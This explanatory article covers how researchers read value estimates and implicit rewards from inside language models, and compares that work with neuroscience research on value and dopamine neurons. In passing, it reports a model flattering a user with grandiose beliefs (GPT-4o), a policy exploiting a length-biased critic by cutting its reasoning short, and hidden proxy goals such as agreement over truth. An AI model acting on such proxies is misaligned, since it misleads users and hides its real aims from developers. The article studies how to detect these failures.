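# Reading value estimates from inside language models to find out what training optimized

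## Reward, value and what training leaves in a model

A value estimate is a forecast of how much reward a decision-maker will collect from its present situation onward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score (the reward) for the results, and shifts its behavior toward what scored well. Developers train large language models partly in this way. A model trained this way may contain some estimate of how good its current answer is, in its internal activity or in the probabilities it gives to words. Researchers have tried several ways to read that estimate.

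A reliable readout of a model's value estimates would let a developer cut off a failing answer early. It might also expose a difference between what the model treats as good and what its developers meant to reward. Such a difference can arise because developers choose the training scores but don't write the model's goals, and a model can earn high scores by pursuing something they didn't intend. It is hard to tell whether any existing readout can expose this, partly because "value" covers several quantities that can differ.

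### A problem in three steps

Suppose a small language model has to find the positive number whose square is 12 more than the number itself. An automatic checker gives 1 point if the model's final answer matches the correct one, 4, and 0 otherwise. That score is the *reward*. The word covers any score that training gives to an output, whether it comes from a checker, people's preferences or a learned model of those preferences. Here the reward arrives only at the end. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) attribute the difficulty of assigning credit to this sparsity, because one point at the end of a long solution does not show which part earned it.

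The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random using these probabilities. The model is called a *policy* when we treat it as the rule that turns the text so far into these probabilities. To keep the arithmetic short, we count each step of the solution as one action, although a real model would use dozens of tokens per step.

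Suppose the model has read the problem but written nothing, and has a 0.50 chance of success. We could check this probability by letting the model finish the problem a thousand times from that point and counting the right answers. The *value* of a point is the total reward expected from there on if the model continues as it usually does. Here the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, so the value equals the probability of success. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this equality.

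The model begins by rewriting the problem as x² − x − 12 = 0, and its chance of success rises to 0.70. It then factors the expression four times out of five, and succeeds with probability 0.80 when it does. Otherwise it uses the quadratic formula, where it tends to make sign errors and succeeds with probability 0.30. The numbers 0.80 and 0.30 are values of the *Q-function*, which gives the total reward expected after taking a particular action at a given point. Averaging them, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, gives the value: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70.

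On this occasion the model picks the formula, so its chance drops to 0.30. Then it gets the signs right after all and writes 4. The *prediction error* of a step, or temporal difference error, is the change in expected reward from one step to the next, plus any reward received:

prediction error = reward received + value after − value before

| Point reached | Value there | Reward received | Prediction error |
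|---|---|---|---|
| Problem read | 0.50 | | |
| Equation rewritten | 0.70 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Quadratic formula chosen | 0.30 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Correct answer written | 1.00 | 0 | +0.70 |
| Score received, nothing left to earn | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The errors add up to 0.50, which is the reward of 1 minus the 0.50 expected at the start. So each step gets credit or blame from a single final score, with positive errors for the good steps and a negative error for the choice of formula. The error is zero when the score arrives, because the value had already reached 1.

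Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out a simplification specific to text. Adding a token has only one possible result, the existing text followed by that token, so the Q-function of an action equals any immediate reward plus the value of the resulting text. The prediction error then measures the action's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse it was than the policy's average at the point where it was chosen.

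Value depends on the policy. A model that never mixed up signs would have a higher value after choosing the quadratic formula, even with the same text, and the value of a given text changes as training changes the model. Value also doesn't measure whether the work so far is correct. The quadratic formula is a correct way to continue, but it is a poor choice for a model that tends to mix up signs.

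### How the scores change the model

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, then to imitate example answers. Training on preferences or rewards comes after that.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model that outputs a single number, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected. Most setups also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the *reference model*, which is the model as it was before this stage. In those setups, training maximizes the score minus the penalty, so researchers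 who say they have recovered "the reward" from inside a model need to specify whether they mean the score alone or the score minus the penalty.

Judging whether an answer did better than expected requires an estimate of the expected reward. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets this estimate from a separate value network, or *critic*. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the critic as typically a copy of the language model with a single-number output attached, which learns to predict the final reward from every partial answer. Venkatraman and colleagues note that, in the simplest setting, a poorly trained critic makes the policy updates noisier but does not bias their average direction.

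Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same human comparisons but needs no reward model, critic or newly generated answers. It makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones than they were under the reference model. The resulting model defines an *implicit reward*, the reward function for which it would be the best policy. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the model's raw token scores can also be treated as a Q-function.

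For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, a program can replace the reward model. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this kind of training prominent. It usually has no critic either. In its best-known algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same problem several times, and the average score is used as the expected score. Every token in an answer then receives the same credit, whether or not it helped.

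Of the algorithms that Lambert compares, only PPO needs a learned value function. Li and colleagues say developers moved away from critics because holding and training one takes a lot of memory and compute, and because its estimates seemed too unreliable to justify the effort. Developers who do train a critic seldom keep it after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) observed that after PPO most people deployed only the policy and did not save or release the value model's checkpoints. Three years later, Li and colleagues still describe the critic as "discarded once training ends".

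Li and colleagues' own critic gives some idea of what is lost when critics are discarded. They trained it alongside a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and it separated that model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a readout scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The critic's AUROC was already about 0.96 after only 256 tokens of a solution, mostly because it could recognize which problems were hard. When Li and colleagues ranked only attempts at the same problem against each other, the critic started near chance and reached 0.84 after 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Any readout of expected success might likewise be tracking the problem rather than the attempt.

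### Where to look once the critic is gone

Only the policy remains after training. Each token enters it as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates the vector based on the earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a *hidden state*. The policy uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

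A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that learns to predict some quantity from a language model's hidden states while the language model stays frozen. To build a probe for value, a researcher has the language model finish many problems, records which attempts ended well, and fits the probe's weights to predict the outcome from hidden states partway through each attempt. A critic's output layer has much the same form, but training a critic also adapts the whole network beneath that layer to forecasting, whereas a probe can use only what the policy already computes.

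A *logit readout* computes its estimate from the logits or token probabilities instead, often by comparing them with those of the reference model. Researchers can also intervene with *steering*, where they add a chosen direction to the hidden states during a run and see how the behavior changes.

Only experiments can show whether a policy contains a value estimate, because there are plausible arguments both ways. Choosing a good next step seems to take some sense of where each option leads, and a model trained on thousands of problems has had many chances to learn the signs of trouble. But a policy only has to weigh its options against each other, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model could therefore prefer an option with value 0.80 to one with value 0.30 without representing either number, and GRPO's update doesn't directly reward accurate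 forecasts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports value-relevant information in the internal states of policies across different domains and model sizes. Its training method, POISE, uses that information to estimate the value that PPO would get from a critic.

### Reward, expected success and preference

When the solver has just chosen the quadratic formula, the checker has given it no reward yet, and will eventually give it 1 or 0 by a rule that the developers wrote. The solver's chance of success is 0.30, and if it has an internal estimate of that chance, the estimate may be close to 0.30 or well off. If the user offered to let it start over, which would restore its chance to 0.50, its response would depend on its preferences. A model with a strong preference for right answers would accept, while one that preferred to finish quickly would carry on, even if it estimated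 its chances perfectly.

The training reward is part of the training setup, and the model may or may not retain traces of it. Expected success is a forecast, and a model can forecast an outcome without preferring it, just as a bookmaker can know the odds on every horse without caring which one wins. A model's preferences show in what it chooses when the options are really available to it.

In an idealized case, all of these coincide. A policy that was perfectly optimal for its training reward, and that forecast this reward accurately, would prefer exactly the options with the highest expected reward. Real models may not meet these conditions, and even for a model that does, "success" has to be defined by some standard. If a reward model overrates long answers, an answer's expected score and its expected correctness diverge. A probe fitted to correctness labels may well detect information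 about correctness, whether or not training rewarded correctness.

An estimate also depends on the information the estimator has. Venkatraman and colleagues gave a critic the solved grid of a sudoku that the policy was still filling in. Privileged information improved training more in this task than in any other they tried. Such a critic may forecast the model's success very well, but its forecast is not the model's own.

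### How a proxy goal stays hidden

The word "proxy" has two easily confused meanings here. Lambert uses it for the reward model, which is separate from the model being trained and stands in for what people want. If training pushes hard enough to raise the reward model's score, the score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. The proxy that matters for readouts is a *proxy objective* inside the trained model. This is something that correlated with the intended goal during training and that the model learned to pursue instead.

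If every user who states an opinion in the training data is right, agreeing with the user and telling the truth require the same answers. A model that aims at agreement and a model that aims at truth can then write the same text and receive the same rewards, so training does not favor one aim over the other. More data of the same kind, or a behavioral test drawn from it, will not distinguish the two models, because their answers differ only when a user is wrong.

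Lambert notes that real preference data may give too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate. His example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model told a user who felt like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". When the data lean that way, training rewards the proxy rather than just failing to penalize it.

A probe fitted on the same data has the same ambiguity. If agreement and truth coincide in every labeled example, a direction in the hidden states that tracks agreement predicts the labels just as well as one that tracks truth.

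Li and colleagues found an example of this in a critic rather than a policy. Long solutions in their data were more often wrong, which partly justified their low scores. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones still scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. The critic had learned length along with correctness. If the critic had served only as a baseline in PPO, this bias would have added little more than noise. When they used its raw score as the reward, the policy exploited the bias and stopped reasoning. They could measure the bias because they had solutions that differed in length but not in outcome, and because they already knew to suspect length.

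## How neuroscience decodes value and prediction errors

Neuroscientists have looked for predictions of reward in brain activity since the 1990s. Like researchers who probe trained language models, they can record activity and observe behavior but can't measure value directly. They infer it from an animal's choices, then look for neurons whose activity tracks the inferred value. This work produced one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. It also led to a dispute over whether the standard test for value neurons can distinguish them from neurons that do something else.

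### From choices to a value for every trial

Consider a rat that chooses over and over between the left and right arms of a maze. Each arm gives water with some probability, and the experimenter changes the probabilities every few dozen trials. The reward that the rat expects from an arm is the arm's *action value*, which is the Q-function under another name. To estimate it, researchers first assume a rule by which the rat learns. The usual rule, which Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) describe in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, keeps one number Q for each action and updates the number for the chosen action after every trial:

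new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and a Q of 0.50 for the left arm, a visit with a drink raises Q to 0.55 and a visit without one lowers it to 0.45. The term in brackets is the prediction error for a trial that ends after one action.

A second formula turns the two numbers into a probability of choosing:

probability of going left = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (Q left − Q right)))

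A large β means the rat nearly always takes the better arm, and a β of zero means it chooses at random. If β is 2.5 and the action values are 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right, the rat goes left about 73% of the time.

The researcher then searches for the α and β that make the rat's choices most probable. With the fitted α, the researcher applies the first formula to the recorded choices and rewards to estimate both action values on every trial.

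The last step is a regression. The researcher counts the electrical pulses, or spikes, that a neuron fires in a short window of each trial, and finds the weighted sum of the two action values that best predicts the count. Dividing each weight by its estimated uncertainty gives its t-value. By convention, a weight is significant if its t-value is above 2 or below -2, which happens only about 5% of the time when the true weight is zero. If exactly one of the two weights is significant, the researcher labels the cell an action-value neuron. Studies using this method reported such neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn from reward, at rates of 10 to 40%, depending on the threshold.

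The value in this regression comes from a learning rule the researcher assumed. Researchers cannot check that value by rerunning the same trial many times, as they can with a language model.

### Dopamine neurons and prediction error

The best-known result concerns prediction errors rather than values. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the activity of dopamine neurons in the macaque midbrain with the error term of temporal difference learning. A later review, *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, summarizes the recordings. When juice arrived without warning, the neurons fired faster. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual signal preceded the juice, the neurons responded to the signal instead of the juice. If the signal came but the juice did not, their firing rate dropped.

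Suppose a drop of juice is a reward of 1. The monkey cannot tell when the next signal will come, so the value just before the signal is close to 0. The formula for the prediction error then gives the direction of each response:

| Event | Reward received | Value before | Value after | Prediction error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | rises |
| Signal that predicts juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | rises |
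| Juice after the signal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| No juice after the signal | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | falls |

These neurons responded to the juice only when the monkey did not expect it, so they were not responding to reward itself. A neuron that represented value would have stayed active from the signal until the juice arrived.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of recorded dopamine neurons behaved this way. It also describes later experiments that tested whether the neurons' activity causes learning. An animal that already expects food after one cue learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because the food causes no prediction error. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats in this situation, and the rats did learn about the second cue. Other researchers briefly inhibited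 the neurons and produced the effect of a negative error.

Dopamine activity only partly matches prediction errors. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions have different activity patterns, many of which do not resemble prediction errors. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and dopamine also contributes to learning in experiments without any reward. Dopamine release also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simple theory predicts no error in this case. Theorists can explain the ramp without changing the learning rule by assuming that value changes nonlinearly with distance to the goal.

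Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine signals mostly fit the simple theory in tasks that theory can solve. Repeating the original finding in more such tasks therefore does little to distinguish the simple theory from richer ones.

### Value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex

A prediction error requires a prediction, and researchers looking for that prediction in the brain concentrated on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. In an experiment that Tremblay and Schultz published in 1999, monkeys worked for different foods, two at a time. Schultz's short account, *OFC reward preference*, describes a neuron that responded more to apple than to cereal, which the monkey liked less. When the alternative was a raisin, which the monkey preferred to apple, the neuron responded to the raisin and no longer to the apple. The apple was the same in both cases,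 so the neuron's response reflected how the apple ranked among the foods on offer.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, measured value on a finer scale. Monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts, and their choices showed how much of one juice was worth a drop of the other. Suppose a monkey picks one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, picks four drops of apple over one of grape, and chooses equally often between one drop of grape and three of apple. For this monkey, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple, so the experimenter can express every offer in the same unit.

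*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reviews this work in monkeys before extending it to mice. It lists three groups of cells: some encode the value of one of the juices on offer, some encode the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some encode only which juice it chose. The value of an offer is an input to the decision, while the other two quantities exist only once the monkey has chosen.

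It is unclear how far such cells encode value on a fixed scale. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) acknowledge that some later recordings found steadier responses than the apple and raisin experiment did, but argue that in most findings the responses still depend on the alternatives. Because a neuron's firing rate is limited, it might represent a real value but rescale it to fit the current options. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to say that the neuron represents a preference. Since a preference is the result of a comparison, the values being compared would then have to be encoded elsewhere, if they exist at all.

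### Decoding patterns from brain scans

Studies in people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains very many neurons, and any single voxel may not follow value closely. Pattern decoding fits a weighted sum over many voxels to predict the value on each trial, then tests the prediction on scans not used in the fitting. A linear probe on a hidden state works the same way, with activations in place of voxels.

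Researchers often estimate the value to decode by fitting a model to each person's choices. In *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value*, LoFaro, Gueguen and colleagues (2025) had 60 people choose between a sure $5 and a lottery. When the odds were known, they modeled the subjective value of an option as its probability times the amount raised to a power α, and fitted α to each person's choices. For someone with α = 1, a 50% chance of $20 has a value of 10, and the sure $5 has a value of 5. For a more cautious person with α = 0.5, both options have a value of about 2.24. The same lottery therefore has a different value for each person, which helps separate neural signals of value from signals of what is on the screen.

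LoFaro and colleagues found that the brain regions that usually track subjective value did so both in people with opioid addiction and in a comparison group, but decoding was less reliable in the people with addiction. Weak decoding is therefore poor evidence that someone's brain doesn't track value.

A harder test is to train the decoder in one condition and apply it in another. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) asked 14 people how much they would pay for snacks and small goods, alone and in pairs, then scanned each person for more than 900 trials. In five frontal areas, a decoder trained on single items predicted the value of pairs, and vice versa. In six other areas, including three parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, transfer was significant only from single items to pairs.

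Cross and colleagues scored each decoder by the correlation between predicted and true values. Correlation ignores stretching or shifting of the scale, so a decoder can rank pairs correctly while getting every amount wrong. The scale did seem to differ between single items and pairs. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain's midline, matched an option's value relative to others of its kind better than its value in dollars, so a single item worth $4 could produce a different level of activity than a pair worth $4.

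Wisniewski, Forstmann and Brass (2019), in *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes*, tested whether a decoder transfers between rewards that people could influence and rewards that came at random. Participants picked one of two tasks and then won either €1 or 10 cents. The decoder distinguished the two outcomes with 64% accuracy when the choice of task affected the reward and 54% when it did not. Its accuracy was 55.5% when it was trained in one condition and tested in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Wisniewski and colleagues concluded that the brain uses a similar code in both conditions and amplifies it when choices affect the reward.

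They also caution that such a decoder may pick up effects of reward, such as attention or preparation to move. Removing differences in reaction time from the data changed little, but reaction time is only a partial measure of attention. Transfer between conditions rules out only explanations that hold in one condition and not the other, so a decoder of attention will also transfer if a larger reward attracts more attention in both.

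### How unrelated neurons pass the test

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the standard regression to simulated neurons, whose function they knew. An artificial learner chose between two actions in four blocks of trials with different reward probabilities, such as 0.1 and 0.5 in one block and 0.9 and 0.5 in another. Each neuron's firing rate followed one of the two action values exactly, apart from the random timing of spikes. The regression labeled 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons and missed the rest because of noise.

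They then simulated neurons that had no connection to the task. Each neuron's firing rate followed a random walk, changing by a small random amount from trial to trial. The regression tested each neuron twice at the 5% level, so slightly less than 10% should have passed by chance. Instead, it labeled 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same share as for the real neurons.

The test produces false positives because its threshold of 2 assumes that every trial is an independent observation. An action value changes slowly because the animal learns slowly, and a drifting firing rate also changes slowly. Over a session of some 170 trials, each may rise and fall only a few times, so the two will often correlate by chance. Longer experiments don't solve the problem. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the false positives did not decrease, because the test counts each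 extra trial as new evidence and so accepts a smaller weight as significant.

The test also produces false positives on recordings from real neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anesthetized rats with action values from their unrelated simulation. The test identified 36% of the motor cortex neurons and 23% of the auditory cortex neurons as value neurons. It identified 43% in recordings from the ventral striatum and a neighboring region in rats, which were also paired with values from a game the rats had never played.

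They proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and with those from many other sessions. A real value neuron's activity should fit the values from its own session better than those from nearly all the others, while a drifting neuron's activity should not. This permutation test passed random-walk neurons only at the rate expected by chance, and still detected 29% of the simulated value neurons. In earlier recordings of 214 neurons from the rat ventral striatum and the neighboring region, it reduced the share classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

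### When a policy looks like a value

False positives can also have causes other than drift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that has no action values. It stores a single number, its inclination toward action 1, and adjusts that number directly after each reward or failure. This is a small version of the policy-gradient methods that train language models without a critic. A researcher who saw only the learner's choices could still fit the usual learning rule to them and compute two action values that the learner never used.

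Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded this learner's policy, the probability of choosing action 1. The standard test labeled 38% of them as action-value neurons. The policy depends on the difference between the fitted action values, so a policy neuron correlates positively with one and negatively with the other. Because spikes are noisy, often only one correlation reaches significance. The test counts the other as no correlation, so it labels the neuron an action-value neuron. When the regression also included the animal's choice, the test still labeled 36% of the policy neurons this way.

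Their solution uses the sum of the two action values. When both arms of a maze pay 80% of the time, a rat has no reason to favor either, and the same holds when both pay 20%. The policy is 50:50 in both cases, but the sum of the values is 1.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. More generally, the covariance of the sum and the difference is

Cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂)

If the experimenter chooses reward probabilities that vary equally for the two actions, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A policy neuron should then correlate with the difference but not the sum, while a neuron that encodes the value of one action should correlate with both. To remove the effect of drift as well, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose mixing the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, marking each combination with its own color, and analyzing only the trials after learning. In simulations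 of this design, 32% of action-value neurons passed the test, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons.

### The reply from recorded neurons

In response, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed their own recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. They first simulated neurons unrelated to the task whose spike counts were as similar from one trial to the next as those of the real neurons. The plain regression labeled more than 10% of these as value neurons, which was above the 5% expected by chance but below the rate in the random-walk simulation. Adding each neuron's spike counts from the previous three trials to a fuller regression reduced false positives to the chance level.

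Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had found that a similar correction failed on their own data, and part of the disagreement is about how slowly neurons' activity drifts. In the simulations of Shin and colleagues, the influence of past activity mostly fades within about ten trials, whereas in a random walk it never fades. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein hold that the correlations that matter last for tens of trials, which is how long the animals take to learn.

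The stronger part of the reply, which does not depend on this simulation, is a set of four tests based on surrogate data. These are artificial or borrowed data that keep the slow changes but break the link between neuron and behavior. In the permutation test, which Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had proposed, Shin and colleagues paired each neuron with the behavior from other sessions. A second test used simulated behavior instead. The other two kept the real behavior and used artificial neurons. To create these, Shin and colleagues split a real neuron's spike counts into waves of different frequencies, then shifted each wave's timing at random without changing its strength. The artificial neuron's activity drifts as much as the original's, but any match with the animal's values is accidental.

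In tests using simulated behavior or artificial neurons, the share of action-value neurons exceeded chance in every rat brain area tested except the dorsolateral striatum. These areas included the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and other parts of the striatum. Fewer neurons passed the permutation test, but their share still exceeded chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

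Shin and colleagues argue that the permutation test was too strict for their experiments. In every session, the better arm switched sides at each new block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials. The action values from two sessions therefore often moved together or in opposite directions, so the activity of a real value neuron would fit the values from many other sessions as well as its own. The objection is reasonable, so a low count under that test doesn't prove that value neurons are absent.

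The reply is less complete on the confusion with policy. Depending on the rat brain area, 26% to 63% of the neurons that passed as action-value neurons also followed the sum of the two values, which a pure policy neuron would not do. Some followed the difference, and 6% to 25% followed both. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had proposed requiring both, but they wanted more than 5% of all neurons to meet that criterion, and these percentages are of the action-value neurons only. Shin and colleagues conclude that most areas mix these signals, in proportions that vary between neurons. Their results make it hard to explain everything by drift or by policy, but are weaker evidence that the brain keeps a separate value for each action, because a neuron that tracks how good the whole situation is would also follow the sum.

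### Whether choice needs values at all

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's policy learner shows that learning to choose well does not require action values. Hayden and Niv go further and argue that the brain may not compute values at all in many choices. By value they mean the worth of a single item on one scale that covers food, money and free time. This is narrower than expected total future reward, but they apply a similar argument to reinforcement learning.

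Their main example pairs a critic with an *actor*, which chooses actions and learns from the critic's prediction errors. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always taking the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is optimal, but the weights no longer show that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third. The critic stores only one average value for the situation, so neither part contains the four action values, although a researcher could fit a set of them to the system's behavior.

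They cite human behavior that fits this picture. In a 2015 study by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to take the latter. That option has the lower expected value, but a learner that stores only "choose this" and "avoid that" would make the same choice. So would a learner that stores each option's value relative to the other in its pair, so the result is stronger evidence against people storing fixed values than against their storing values at all.

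Hayden and Niv also point out a circularity. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices, such as attention or habit, will correlate with the inferred value. They suggest two tests to get around this. If value neurons exist, their response to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should match their response to one picture that promises 0.2 ml. Their response should also stay the same when mere exposure makes an animal like an option more without changing what the option delivers. They note that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change under manipulations like the second.

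A later study of pairs by Cross and colleagues comes close to the first proposal, with mixed results. The decoders transferred between single items and pairs, which suggests a shared code, but the code changed scale. The participants' own valuations were not additive either, since each dollar of an item's separate price added only about 73 cents to the price of a pair.

Other findings support the value account. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about the orbitofrontal cortex, describes neurons that respond to an odor because it predicts a certain juice. Their response weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odor and juice haven't changed, so the neurons can't be encoding only their identity. Hayden and Niv could answer that the animal's preference has also changed, which this experiment can't rule out.

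The circularity is less severe for a language model. A checker or reward model scores the language model's answers independently of its choices, so a researcher can compare a readout of expected success with the actual scores. A readout of the language model's preferences has no such outside standard, so the problem there is the same as in animals.

### Drift, policy and use in any decoder

Researchers have since applied the names "value neuron" and "dopamine neuron" to parts of language models, where the difficulties of identifying such neurons in brains also arise. One is slow drift, which affects any decoder that uses many measurements from one sequence. Expected reward and many activations change gradually over a long answer, so ten thousand tokens from twenty answers may contain little more independent evidence than twenty observations. Testing on new answers doesn't always solve this,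 because if the chance of success tends to rise toward the end of an answer, a decoder that has learned only position will predict success in new answers too. Pairing the activations from one answer with the values from another shows how well a decoder can score on shared drift alone.

Value and policy are just as easy to confuse in a model that gives better options a higher probability, because any signal that tracks an option's probability will also predict its value. Comparing two problems can separate them if the model is equally undecided between two next steps on both, but is likely to solve one and unlikely to solve the other.

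A signal can also be decodable without affecting behavior. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that the discovery of value neurons matters because it is supposed to show that the brain computes values and uses them to decide. Correlations cannot establish that the brain uses these values. Researchers have therefore tried to disturb the orbitofrontal cortex, with results that do not all agree. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) found that electrical stimulation of this region disrupts the comparison of values. The mouse study likewise found that shutting down part of the region disrupts choices between juices.

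But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports a negative result, and Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, stress that animals do not need the region when they have experienced the values directly. These studies differ in species, task and the exact area involved, so they may not contradict each other. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that value signals also appear in several other regions, and that disturbing those regions affects choices too. An animal might lose one copy of the signal and choose normally with another, so an intervention that leaves choices unchanged does not prove that the signal was unused. The case for dopamine is stronger because the theory predicted, before anyone tested it, that extra firing would make rats learn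 about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

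## Reading reward from output probabilities

Neuroscientists have to use a few hundred trials to estimate how likely an animal is to choose each option. Researchers can calculate exactly how likely a language model is to give any answer, even one it would almost never write. If they also have the reference model, they can measure how much training changed each probability. If training found the best possible policy, these changes show how training scored one answer relative to another.

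### From the best policy to the reward

Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. The penalty for a single answer is

penalty = β × log(trained model's probability / reference model's probability)

where log is the natural logarithm and β is a positive number that the developers choose. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

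If one answer to a prompt had a higher reward minus penalty than another, training could raise the average by moving some probability to it from the other answer. This would increase the first answer's penalty and reduce the second's, so the gap would shrink. At the best policy no such move helps, which means that reward minus penalty is the same constant, c, for every answer to the prompt. Solving for the probabilities gives

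best policy's probability = reference model's probability × e^((reward − c) / β)

where c takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves that no other policy does as well. Solving for the reward instead gives

reward = β × log(best policy's probability / reference model's probability) + c

The first term is the implicit reward. The solver from the earlier example earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If its reference model is right half the time and β = 0.5, the best policy is right 88.1% of the time. The implicit reward is then 0.5 × log(0.881 / 0.5) = 0.28 for a right answer and 0.5 × log(0.119 / 0.5) = −0.72 for a wrong one. These differ by 1, as the true rewards do, but both are too low by c, which is 0.72 here.

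DPO uses this formula to predict which of two answers people prefer. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the two models give these log-probabilities:

| Answer | Trained model | Reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −15 | +3 | 0.3 |
| B | −14 | −13 | −1 | −0.1 |

Training has made A about 20 times as likely as before and B less than half as likely. The usual model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

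probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.3 − (−0.1)))) = 0.60

The unknown c cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. If people did prefer A, DPO's loss for this pair is −log 0.60 = 0.51. It was 0.69 before training, when the two models were identical and the prediction was 50%. The choice of β affects the strength of the prediction but not which answer ranks higher. With β = 1, the same log-probabilities would give 98%.

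An answer can have a negative implicit reward without having scored badly in training. The solver's reference model is right half the time, so the average implicit reward of its answers is (0.28 − 0.72) / 2 = −0.22. Rafailov and colleagues show that this average is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference model. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the preferred answers. Those answers are then typical of what it writes, so even their implicit rewards tend to fall. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell, while the gap between them grew.

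Implicit rewards also can't be compared across prompts, because c differs from one prompt to the next. Suppose the reference model solves an easy problem 95% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 on both, but with β = 0.5, its implicit reward is 0.02 on the easy problem and 0.86 on the hard one.

### Logits as a Q-function

The formulas above treat a whole answer as one choice. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version for single tokens. At each point in the text, the best policy under the penalty satisfies

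probability of a token = e^((Q − V) / β)

where Q belongs to the token and V to the point. Since the probabilities must add up to 1,

V = β × log(sum of e^(Q / β) over all tokens)

A language model turns its logits into probabilities in the same way, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum. If β is 1, we can therefore treat the logits as the Q-function and the logarithm of that sum, called the *log-sum-exp*, as the value. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the value is log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13.

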